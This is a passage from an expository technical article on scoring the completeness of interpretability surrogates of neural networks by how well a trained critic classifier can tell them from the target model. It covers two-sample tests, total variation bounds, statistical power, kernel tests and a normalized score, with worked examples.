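# Measuring how complete an explanation of an AI model is by what an adversarial critic can still detect

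## Explanations as stand-ins, and what it means for one to be complete

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Some explanations work as programs that a researcher can run in place of the network, or one part of it, to see what they output. Such an explanation is called a surrogate, and the network it explains is the target model. A surrogate has to be simpler than its target to be useful, so it usually leaves something out. One proposal for measuring what is missing is to train a critic, a separate classifier that tries to distinguish the target model's behavior from the surrogate's. Under this proposal, any difference the critic can still detect counts as unexplained behavior.

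A neural network is a long calculation that passes an input, such as text in numerical form, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, after which they stay the same for every input. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input. A language model outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write text, the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. Most language models are transformers, whose layers combine attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately.

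Someone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly and overwrite any of them to see what changes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this person to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will, and point out that such access has not by itself produced understanding. They want an explanation to compress the network into a much shorter description that is still detailed enough to run.

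### The surrogate framework

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general account of explanations as surrogates. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. In the paper's account, an analyst has to specify three things. The first is a class of admissible explanations, $\mathcal{E}$, such as all subnetworks of the target model or all linear classifiers. The second is a set of questions about the target, with a distribution $\mu$ that weights them. Some questions are only about observed behavior (what does the network output on this prompt?) and others are about interventions (what would it output if someone set this activation to zero?). The third is an error measure, $D$, which compares the target's answer with the surrogate's.

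Write $T(q)$ for the target model's answer to a question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer of the surrogate that explanation $e$ provides. The error of $e$ is then the average

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(T(q), S_e(q))\big].$$

The residual risk is the smallest value of $L_\mu(e)$ over the class $\mathcal{E}$, the error that remains even with the best admissible explanation. If a surrogate does badly, searching the class for a better one can help only if the residual risk is well below the surrogate's own error. Otherwise, no explanation in the class fits well.

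A small example from the same paper shows how much an explanation's error depends on the questions it must answer. The network receives a single bit $X$, which is 1 with probability $p$. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The network therefore repeats its input, and either node alone would be enough for this. The candidate explanations keep both nodes, only $A$, only $B$, or neither, and fix any missing node at 0. If the only question is what the network outputs for a given input, the first three candidates have zero error, while the empty one always outputs 0 and has error $p$. If the questions also cover what happens when $A$ is forced to 1, the $B$-only explanation has errors too. The network then outputs 1 whatever the input, but the $B$-only explanation has no $A$ to force, so it still repeats the input and is wrong whenever $X$ is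 0. When the questions cover forcing each of the two nodes, only the explanation that keeps both has zero error.

The framework does not specify which questions are the right ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that no combination of class, questions and error measure suits every purpose, and that an analyst could choose one that favors a preferred explanation. To address this, it recommends that researchers report the choice along with the result.

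Several kinds of surrogate recur in work on language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and it becomes a surrogate when the network runs on the rewritten activations instead of the originals. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the input-output function of a layer, usually an MLP, so that it can replace the layer. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that is thought to carry out a particular task. Researchers run it alone by ablating the other parts, which means removing them or overwriting their activations. Decomposed weights split the network's parameters into simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train these pieces to preserve the network's behavior even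 under ablations that an adversarial search selects to destroy it. A distilled model is a separate model, typically smaller or simpler, trained to copy the target's outputs.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses "surrogate" differently, to mean an open language model that stands in for a closed one, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. This kind of surrogate serves a different purpose from an explanation, since the open model may be no easier to understand than the closed one.

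### Complete, faithful, readable

People often praise an explanation as "faithful" or "complete" without saying which of three properties they mean. Completeness is how much of the target model's behavior the surrogate reproduces within a stated scope. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the surrogate produces that behavior through the same internal steps as the target model. Readability is whether a person can follow the surrogate.

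A full copy of the network has the first two in full but explains nothing, because nobody can read billions of weights. A lookup table can be easy to read yet share no mechanism with the network. Suppose the target is a network that has learned to add, and the scope is sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A table of 10,000 rows reproduces every answer, and each row is easy to read, but the table doesn't add. It also has no row for 100 + 3, which is outside the scope, so a claim of completeness means little unless the scope is stated.

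Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the first two properties similarly. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has mechanistic faithfulness, which they call explanatory faithfulness, to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer closely match the model's activations. The $B$-only explanation of the two-route network passes the behavioral test on ordinary inputs but omits half the mechanism. Matching outputs also does not narrow the mechanism to one candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network in which two different algorithms both have perfect implementations.

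An explanation can also be right about the mechanism but badly incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an analysis that correctly finds an MLP retrieving facts about Paris but misses the other pathways that contribute to the same answer. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioral variance. An explanation can even be readable when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews work in which sparse autoencoders produced interpretable-looking features from transformers with random weights.

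The tension between these properties is easiest to see in cross-layer transcoders, in which features read at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced every MLP of an 18-layer model with such features, the surrogate's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The researchers could make the match exact on any single prompt by freezing the original's attention patterns and normalization factors and adding a correction at each layer for whatever the features got wrong. But these corrections are taken from the original run, so the repaired surrogate is complete for the same reason that a full copy is, and the corrections are no more readable than the activations they came from.

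So a completeness score alone will always favor the copy, and it needs to be paired with a measure of simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, and a correct explanation can exceed that limit.

### Other things called completeness

The word was taken before anyone thought of critics. In 2020 Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to sets of concepts, by which they meant directions in a network's activations that stand for something recognizable, such as grass in the background of a photograph. Their procedure reduces each input to a list of numbers saying how strongly each concept is present. A small trained network maps that list back into activations, the rest of the original network finishes the calculation, and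 the result is a prediction based on the concepts alone. The score is

$$\eta = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{network}} - a_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy: the best that the concepts allow, that of random guessing, and the network's own. A score of 1 means that the concepts carry enough information to match the network's accuracy. Their illustration is a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of $m$ independent coin flips come up heads. Given all $m$ flips as concepts, the score is 1. Withhold a single flip and the others say nothing about the answer, so the score drops to 0.

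This measures sufficiency, which differs from completeness as defined above because it compares two accuracies, each measured against the true labels. A set of concepts could therefore score 1 even if the predictions made from it were wrong on different inputs than the network's predictions, and a critic that saw inputs and outputs together could detect the difference.

Later authors use the word in other ways. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines completeness as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, and reports the mean squared error. Barez and colleagues define it as how much of a behavior the identified components explain, which is closer to the behavioral sense. They propose three metrics: loss recovery (how much of the performance lost under ablation a reconstruction restores), behavioral coverage (the share of prompts on which the components have a meaningful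 effect) and unexplained variance (the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses). Some authors use completeness as a synonym for faithfulness. The behavioral definition is the one that matters for a critic, because a critic can only respond to differences in what the two systems do.

### What any score takes for granted

Even when the property is fixed, two reasonable measures can disagree about which explanation has more of it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for explanations that mark which parts of an input mattered to a decision. Two of its three measures are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when only the marked words are kept, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when the marked words are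 deleted, and a large fall is good.

Suppose a classifier scores how positive a film review is. It starts from 0.5, adds 0.3 if the review contains "superb" or "wonderful" (with no extra credit for both), and adds 0.15 for "recommended". A review containing all three words scores 0.95. One explanation of that score marks "superb" and another marks "recommended". Keeping only "superb" lowers the score by 0.15, while keeping only "recommended" lowers it by 0.30, so "superb" is better on sufficiency. Deleting "superb" changes nothing because "wonderful" is still there, while deleting "recommended" lowers the score by 0.15, so "recommended" is better on comprehensiveness. Both measures are correct about the classifier, but they test different things, and redundancy in the model makes them disagree, much as it did with nodes $A$ and $B$.

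Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to the choice of which comparisons to make, what counts as a favorable response, and how to combine the results. Their proof concerns marked inputs rather than surrogates, but these three choices correspond closely to the questions, the error measure and the average in the surrogate framework. A critic's score involves all three too. The error measure alone can make a surrogate look better than it is. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), the surrogates are linear models trained to mimic a network, and the measure is $R^2$, the share of variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate's predictions account for. Surrogates could score high on this and still fail to recover the network's accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases they did substantially worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

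Averaging can hide just as much. A surrogate that agrees with its target on 999 of 1,000 prompts has a mean error near zero, even if the target does something dangerous on the remaining prompt.

### Forecasting a model and telling it from its surrogate

One could instead judge an explanation by what it lets a person predict. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Turing test for interpretability", which a system passes for a given user if that user can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. In the paper's example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. By trial he learns that turning the wheel up gives more heat and, oddly, a lower number on the display. He can then reason in terms of heat and comfort and reach the same result as the machine. Formally, translating the machine's state into the user's concepts and then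 drawing an inference must give the same result as drawing the inference first and translating afterwards. Checking this in full for $n$ yes-or-no variables means going through $2^n$ states. A surrogate adds to the work, because it needs one reliable mapping from the target model to the surrogate and another from the surrogate to the person.

In Turing's own test, a judge tried to tell a machine from a human, which is closer to what a critic does. The formal notion is indistinguishability, which *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines for predictors of uncertain events. A predictor passes if every test in a fixed class accepts real outcomes and simulated ones at rates within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The definition carries over if the target model supplies the real outcomes, the surrogate replaces the predictor, and critics replace the tests. The guarantee holds only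 for the chosen class, so a surrogate that passes every weak test may fail a stronger one.

The two standards give different results when behavior is random. For a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the best forecast is always heads, which is right 90 percent of the time. But a critic can detect a surrogate that always outputs heads as soon as the real coin lands tails. A second coin with the same bias would match the first on only 82 percent of tosses, yet a critic who sees only the tosses could not tell them apart. Language models usually draw their text at random, so a good surrogate for one should resemble the second coin. The standards also differ in what a failure means. A person may forecast badly because the surrogate is wrong or because they could not follow it, so a forecasting test mixes completeness with readability, which a critic does not measure.

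In the critic proposal, a classifier learns to distinguish the target model's examples from the surrogate's, using equal numbers of each, and is then tested on examples it has not seen. Its accuracy above chance is taken as a measure of the behavior that the surrogate leaves unexplained, within the scope the examples cover.

Parts of this idea are already in use. Statisticians train classifiers to check whether two samples come from the same source, engineers who distill models sometimes train a discriminator against the copy, and Bushnaq and colleagues build an adversary into the training of their decomposition. But the idea has hardly been tried as a way to score explanations. None of the three completeness metrics that Barez and colleagues listed in November 2026 involves a trained critic, and no study published by early December 2026 appears to measure the completeness of a language model's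 explanation mainly by what a critic can still detect.

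## The critic's score and what it estimates

The procedure behind the critic's score comes from statistics. It is a two-sample test, meaning a method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied the version that trains a classifier, an idea they credit to a 2003 paper by Friedman. The procedure has five steps when applied to a target model and a surrogate.

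1. Choose a distribution of inputs that represents the scope, and draw inputs from it.
2. Run the target model on some of the inputs and the surrogate on an equal number of others. Each input, together with its output, is one example.
3. Label each example with the system that produced it, shuffle the examples, and split them into a training part and a test part.
4. Train the critic on the training part to output the probability that an example came from the target model.
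5. On the test part, label an example "target" if that probability is above one half and "surrogate" otherwise. The score is the share of correct labels.

If the two systems behave identically, the critic's accuracy stays near one half. Its advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, which ranges from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection). For example, an accuracy of 0.56 gives an advantage of 0.12.

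If researchers run both systems on the same inputs, they have to keep both examples for each input on the same side of the split. Otherwise the critic could memorize the target's answer to an input during training and label the remaining example "surrogate" by elimination, without learning anything about the surrogate.

The test compares distributions because single outputs reveal very little. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out that two different answers from a language model may well come from the same distribution.

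### From accuracy to total variation

Write $P$ for the distribution of the target's examples and $Q$ for the distribution of the surrogate's. The inputs have the same distribution in both, so any difference lies in the outputs. Whatever the critic has learned, its rule amounts to a set $A$ of examples that it labels "target". With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\big(1 - Q(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(A) - Q(A)\big).$$

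The critic's advantage is therefore $P(A) - Q(A)$. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest value of this difference over all sets $A$, so the best possible advantage is $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ and the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, where the aim is to check whether two versions of a self-driving car faced comparable traffic.

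Total variation is also the fraction of one distribution's probability that would have to move to turn it into the other. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) uses this interpretation as motivation. If a critic's true advantage is 0.12, at least 12 percent of the surrogate's outputs would have to change to match the target.

The words "at least" are needed because a real critic uses only the one set $A$ that its training happened to produce, so its true advantage can be smaller than the total variation distance but never larger. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the shortfall in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*. They fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data from a mixture of several and calculated from the formulas that the best possible accuracy in telling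 the two apart was 0.65. A neural network trained on too few examples scored 0.5, and so did one with too few hidden units. They warn that anyone who wants a low score can get one by putting little effort into the classifier. The people who built an explanation's surrogate may have this incentive, since they may also train its critic.

Accuracy depends only on which side of one half each probability falls. Training usually minimizes a finer measure, log loss, which is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the critic gave to the correct label. A critic that always outputs one half has a log loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The best critic outputs $p(z)/(p(z)+q(z))$ for an example $z$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities (or densities) that the two systems give it. Its log loss is

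$$\frac12\int\left[p\ln\frac{p+q}{p} + q\ln\frac{p+q}{q}\right]dz = \ln 2 - \mathrm{JS}(P,Q).$$

Here $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from $P$ and from $Q$ to an equal mixture of the two. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of probabilities, in nats. *KGAN* (2017) contains this derivation for generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a classifier of this kind. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) credits the link to the original 2014 paper on such networks by Goodfellow and colleagues. For a surrogate, the result means that $\ln 2$ minus the critic's true log loss is a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A critic that is confidently wrong can have a log loss above $\ln 2$, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

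### A surrogate that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs

Suppose the target model answers every input with "A" or "B". It answers "A" with probability 0.9, except on 1 percent of inputs, where the probability is 0.1. The surrogate answers "A" with probability 0.9 on every input.

The critic can detect nothing on the ordinary inputs. On the odd ones the two probabilities differ by 0.8, so the total variation distance is $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$. The best critic attributes "B" on an odd input to the target and "A" to the surrogate, and is right 90 percent of the time. It guesses on all other inputs, so its overall accuracy is $0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.504$.

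The KL divergence is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 1.76 nats, on an odd input and about 0.018 nats averaged over all inputs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0037 nats, so even the best critic lowers its log loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6895. These averaged differences look negligible even though the surrogate's most probable answer is wrong on one input in a hundred.

How many test examples would it take to notice? The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power. If the two systems are identical, the accuracy on $n$ test examples varies around one half with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Someone who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm will therefore announce a difference when accuracy exceeds $\tfrac12 + 1.645/(2\sqrt n)$. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that if the critic's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, the power is approximately

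$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt n - z_{1-\alpha}/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 at 5 percent. In the example $\epsilon$ is 0.004, and a power of 80 percent requires about 97,000 test examples, half from each system. With 2,000 examples, the test would detect the difference about 10 percent of the time, which is not much better than its false-alarm rate.

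These figures assume a critic that already uses the best rule, so they exclude the examples needed to train it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test. Large differences take far fewer examples to detect. In their experiments, a network with 20 hidden units reliably distinguished conference papers about Bayesian methods from papers about deep learning using 216 test examples.

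Much of the sample size needed in the 1 percent example comes from discarding the critic's confidence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, point out that an accuracy test treats a highly confident label the same as a coin toss, which makes the result much noisier. In this example, 99 percent of the labels are coin tosses. If the critic's score were instead 0 on ordinary inputs, and +1 or −1 on odd inputs depending on whether the label was right, about 1,000 test examples would be enough for the same error rate and power. About ten of them would be odd inputs, and nine correct labels out of ten are unlikely to be luck. A critic that could choose its inputs would need even fewer test examples.

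### Putting bounds on the gap

A surrogate almost never matches its target exactly, and a sufficiently large test will detect that. Michel and Näf make this argument about data in general and conclude that a test should report the size of the difference as well as the verdict. They construct a number that the true total variation distance exceeds with high probability. For a critic with a fixed cutoff, it is

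$$\hat\lambda = \hat A_T + \hat A_S - 1 - z_{1-\alpha}\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat A_T$ and $\hat A_S$ are the shares of target and surrogate examples that the critic labels correctly, and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error of their sum. With equal numbers of examples, $\hat A_T + \hat A_S - 1$ is the critic's measured advantage, so the formula subtracts a margin for sampling error from it. In large samples, the result is above the true distance with probability at most $\alpha$.

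A cutoff of one half is best for accuracy but can be bad for detecting rare differences. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 points from a 12-dimensional normal distribution and another 10,000 from a near-copy in which 1 percent of the points came from a shifted cluster. With a cutoff of one half, a standard classifier assigned 4,850 points from the second sample and 4,879 from the first to the second sample. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the samples had the same source) was 0.65. With the same data and classifier but a cutoff of 0.7, only 75 points from the second sample and 13 from the first were assigned to the second, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. Trying many cutoffs and reporting the best would normally invalidate the bound, so Michel and Näf also derive an estimator that searches over cutoffs and remains valid. In this simulation, it gave a positive bound,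 while the cutoff of one half gave zero.

Lu and colleagues give a lower bound on the total variation distance that holds for a fixed critic at any sample size. Written in terms of the critic's advantage, the bound is the measured advantage minus a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With 20,000 test examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.017, so a measured advantage of 0.12 supports the claim that the distance is at least 0.10. Lu and colleagues use a tighter formula, the Wilson bound, in their experiments.

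None of these margins includes the variation between training runs. Retraining a critic with different initial weights or training examples changes its true accuracy, and a larger test set doesn't reduce this variation. Lu and colleagues therefore train the classifier repeatedly and report the spread. Their classifiers distinguished driving data from different weeks with 53.3 ± 0.9 percent accuracy and data from different regions with 66.5 ± 0.6 percent accuracy, which correspond to advantages of 0.067 and 0.330.

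A p-value would be a poor substitute for these numbers because it could make a fairly good surrogate and a bad one look the same. In Lu and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, accuracy was 0.531 for one pair of datasets and 0.649 for another, but the p-value was 0.012 for both, the lowest their shuffling procedure could produce.

### Kernel tests and Model Equality Testing

It is possible to compare two systems without training a critic at all. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two examples are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses it to compare two samples, and its squared form is

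$$\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,w)],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are independent examples from the target and $w$ and $w'$ are independent examples from the surrogate. If the systems are identical, examples are as similar across systems as within them, and the expression is zero. To judge whether a positive value could be chance, researchers shuffle the labels many times and recompute it. When the kernel is fixed in advance, every example can go into the test.

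*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this to language models. Many companies sell access to open models, and some save money by running altered versions without telling customers. The test compares completions from a company's service with completions from the published weights. Its kernel is zero for completions of different prompts. For completions of the same prompt, it counts the positions where their tokens match, so it is related to the Hamming distance.

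The test's power was first measured on five open models altered by watermarking or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. The prompts were 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, each completion had up to 50 tokens, and the false-alarm rate was 5 percent. With an average of ten completions per prompt from each system, the median power was 77.4 percent. Power was high against every alteration except 16-bit weights, where it was much lower. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half of the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages. It nearly always detected text from a different model, although power was lower for pairs within the Llama family, at about 75 percent.

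In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 services from nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services were as far from the published weights as a different language model would have been.

The same test would work with a surrogate in place of the service, and it would take little compute. However, a fixed kernel can miss differences however many samples it gets. Suppose the target answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, while the surrogate answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each word fills each position half of the time in both systems, so the position-by-position kernel gives a distance of zero, although a trained critic could label every example correctly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can be zero for different distributions. Some other kernels avoid this in principle but can need far more data. For example,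 one counts exact duplicates, and a small sample of long completions may contain none.

Liu and colleagues prove that the accuracy test is itself a kernel test, with a kernel that equals one quarter if the critic labels both examples "target" and zero otherwise. The MMD is then half the critic's advantage. They also train a neural network to supply a richer kernel, choosing its weights to maximize the test's power. In their experiments, this test outperformed both simple kernels and ordinary classifiers. A researcher who only wants to know whether a surrogate differs from its target should probably use such a test. Accuracy is easier to interpret, though, which matters more for a score that people will compare across explanations.

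More recent work uses a reference that a person could read. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) tests a language model against a weighted automaton, which is a network of states with weights on the transitions between them. The automaton's probabilities are known exactly, so only the language model has to be sampled. The test is meant to accept the automaton if the summed absolute difference in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, is below a chosen tolerance, and to reject it if the difference is above. Because texts can have any length, the algorithm first truncates the set of possible strings to a finite one. The method makes the right comparison for an explanation, although it requires this kind of surrogate and gives a verdict at one tolerance, not a score.

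### Small differences add up over long outputs

Language models write hundreds of tokens, and a critic can combine weak evidence from all of them. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token, given the text so far. If the divergence between the surrogate and the model averages 0.01 nats per token, it totals 5 nats over 500 tokens.

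What this means for detection depends on how the divergence is spread out. A standard inequality says that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. At 5 nats this is 0.997, which permits an accuracy of up to 0.998. If the 5 nats consist of many small, independent differences spread evenly over the text, the best possible accuracy is about 0.94. (The log-ratio of the two probabilities is then roughly normal, with a mean of 5 nats for the target's texts, −5 for the surrogate's and a variance of 10.)

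A large KL divergence allows near-certain detection but does not guarantee it. Suppose instead that the surrogate is almost perfect on 99 percent of texts, and that on the remaining 1 percent the target writes 500 tokens that are each about 2.7 times less likely under the surrogate than under the target. Those tokens contribute one nat each, so the average over all texts is still 0.01 nats per token and the total is still about 5 nats. But the total variation distance is only 0.01, so no critic can exceed an accuracy of 0.505 on single texts.

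*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that pooling tokens works in practice, at least under favorable conditions. It checks whether a company is running the model it claims to run. The method repeats the calculation with the same random seed and measures how far the company's token scores below the one the reference model would have chosen. A single token usually carries too little signal to decide, but over 300 tokens the method separated models with 4-bit weights from correctly served ones almost perfectly. However, the shared seed removes nearly all the randomness of sampling, and a critic comparing a target with its surrogate would not normally have a shared seed.

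Small differences across many dimensions can also add up and make a good surrogate score badly. Bischoff and colleagues shifted every dimension of a distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to see in any one dimension, and found that the classifier's accuracy rose as they added dimensions. For independent normal dimensions, the best possible accuracy is 0.55 with one dimension and 0.89 with a hundred. They also fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One produced visibly better images than the other, but a classifier separated both from the real images with an accuracy of 1.0. The score can't rank surrogates that have all reached this maximum.

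### A normalized score

A raw advantage of 0.12 is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect surrogate and a useless one would get from the same critic. A normalized score uses both as reference points:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{surrogate}} - a_{\text{floor}}}{a_{\text{null}} - a_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Each $a$ is the advantage of a critic trained by the same recipe on the same distribution of inputs. The first critic compares the target with the surrogate, the second compares it with another run of the target to measure the noise floor, and the third compares it with a null surrogate, which is deliberately uninformative. If the three advantages are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.60, the score is $1 - 0.10/0.58$, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means that the surrogate is no easier to detect than a rerun of the target, and a score of 0 means that it is as easy to detect as the null surrogate.

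The noise floor is needed because even two runs of the same model may not follow exactly the same distribution. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, always chose its most likely token, and still produced 80 different outputs. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how busy the server is. Different hardware adds more variation. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of chip as equally legitimate, one of their two models became harder to distinguish from a version with a slightly higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes outputs more random). The floor should therefore be measured on the same hardware and software as the surrogate comparison, because a floor measured across many setups could hide real errors.

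Economists arrived at almost the same formula for a different purpose. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, wanted to know how much of the predictable part of human behavior a theory captures. Their ratio is

$$\frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{theory}} - E_{\text{best}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}},$$

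where each $E$ is a prediction error on new data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) rewrites the ratio in the form on the right, which matches the critic's score term by term. The naive rule plays the part of the null surrogate, and the error of the best possible predictor plays the part of the noise floor.

One of Fudenberg and colleagues' applications uses 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout and has a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory reduces this to 99.67, and cumulative prospect theory, which lets people weigh probabilities unevenly, reduces it to 67.38. The lowest achievable error is about 65.58, not zero, because different students give different answers to the same lottery. They estimated this limit with a table of the average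 answer to each lottery. On their measure, expected utility theory is 11 percent complete and prospect theory is 95 percent complete.

These percentages depend heavily on the naive rule. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a cruder rule would have made prospect theory look even more complete. The effect is larger for a weak theory. If the naive rule's error were 200, expected utility would rise from 11 percent to 75 percent without predicting any better, while prospect theory would rise only from 95 percent to 99 percent. The critic's score depends on the null surrogate in the same way. The table below keeps the surrogate at 0.12 and the floor at 0.02, and uses invented but plausible values for three null surrogates that each output a single token.

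| Null surrogate | Critic's advantage against it | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks tokens uniformly at random | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Picks tokens at the target's overall frequencies | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| A small language model trained on similar text | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, suggests choosing among such baselines by asking what the person using the baseline is supposed to know. Someone who knows only the range of possible answers would spread their predictions evenly over it, like the uniform null in the table. Someone who has seen everybody's answers but knows nothing about a particular person would predict the overall distribution, like the null that uses the target's frequencies. The second null seems the better default for an explanation, because the surrogate then gets credit only for capturing how the output depends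 on the input, not for matching how common each word is.

A surrogate's score also depends on the inputs in its scope. Fudenberg and colleagues found a similar effect with a model of how people play unfamiliar games, which was 68 percent complete on one set of games and 97 percent complete on another, where the players' choices were easier to predict. The score should also come from inputs that nobody used to build the surrogate, because fitting can raise the score. Einsiedler found that when theories used parameter values from earlier literature instead of values fitted to the data, prospect theory kept 66 percent of its completeness and a rival, disappointment aversion, kept 3 percent.

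The two measures reward different things. If the error is the share of wrong guesses, a surrogate that always outputs heads for the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time is 100 percent complete by the economists' ratio, but a critic has an advantage of 0.1 against it.

The critic's score has two further weaknesses. First, each measured advantage estimates a lower bound on a total variation distance, but a ratio of lower bounds is not itself a bound. A weak critic will usually detect a crude null surrogate and miss the subtler faults of a good surrogate, which raises the score. Second, the score depends on the length of the outputs. In the earlier case of 0.01 nats per token, spread evenly, the best critic has an advantage of about 0.38 on texts of 50 tokens and 0.89 on texts of 500. With a floor of 0.02 and a null that the critic always detects, the normalized score falls from 0.63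 to 0.12, although the surrogate's per-token accuracy is unchanged. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they share a text length and a null surrogate. If a paper reports the three raw advantages, readers can recompute the score with a different null.

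## What the critic is shown, and how to read what it finds

The critic's score also depends on how much of each example the critic receives. It could receive the output alone, the output with its input, or the internal activations as well. Each addition can raise the best possible advantage but never lower it, because a critic can ignore the extra information. Alternatively, the critic could receive only the part of the input or activations that the explanation leaves out, and predict what the target model does from that alone.

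### Outputs alone, and outputs with their inputs

Suppose a target model answers 100 equally common questions, each with a different answer, and the surrogate answers every question with one of those 100 answers picked at random. Both systems then give each answer 1 percent of the time and differ only in how they pair answers with questions, so a critic that receives only outputs has an advantage of 0. A critic that also receives the questions can learn which answer belongs to which question and label only the matching pairs "target". It labels all of the target's examples correctly and 1 percent of the surrogate's incorrectly, so its advantage is 0.99.

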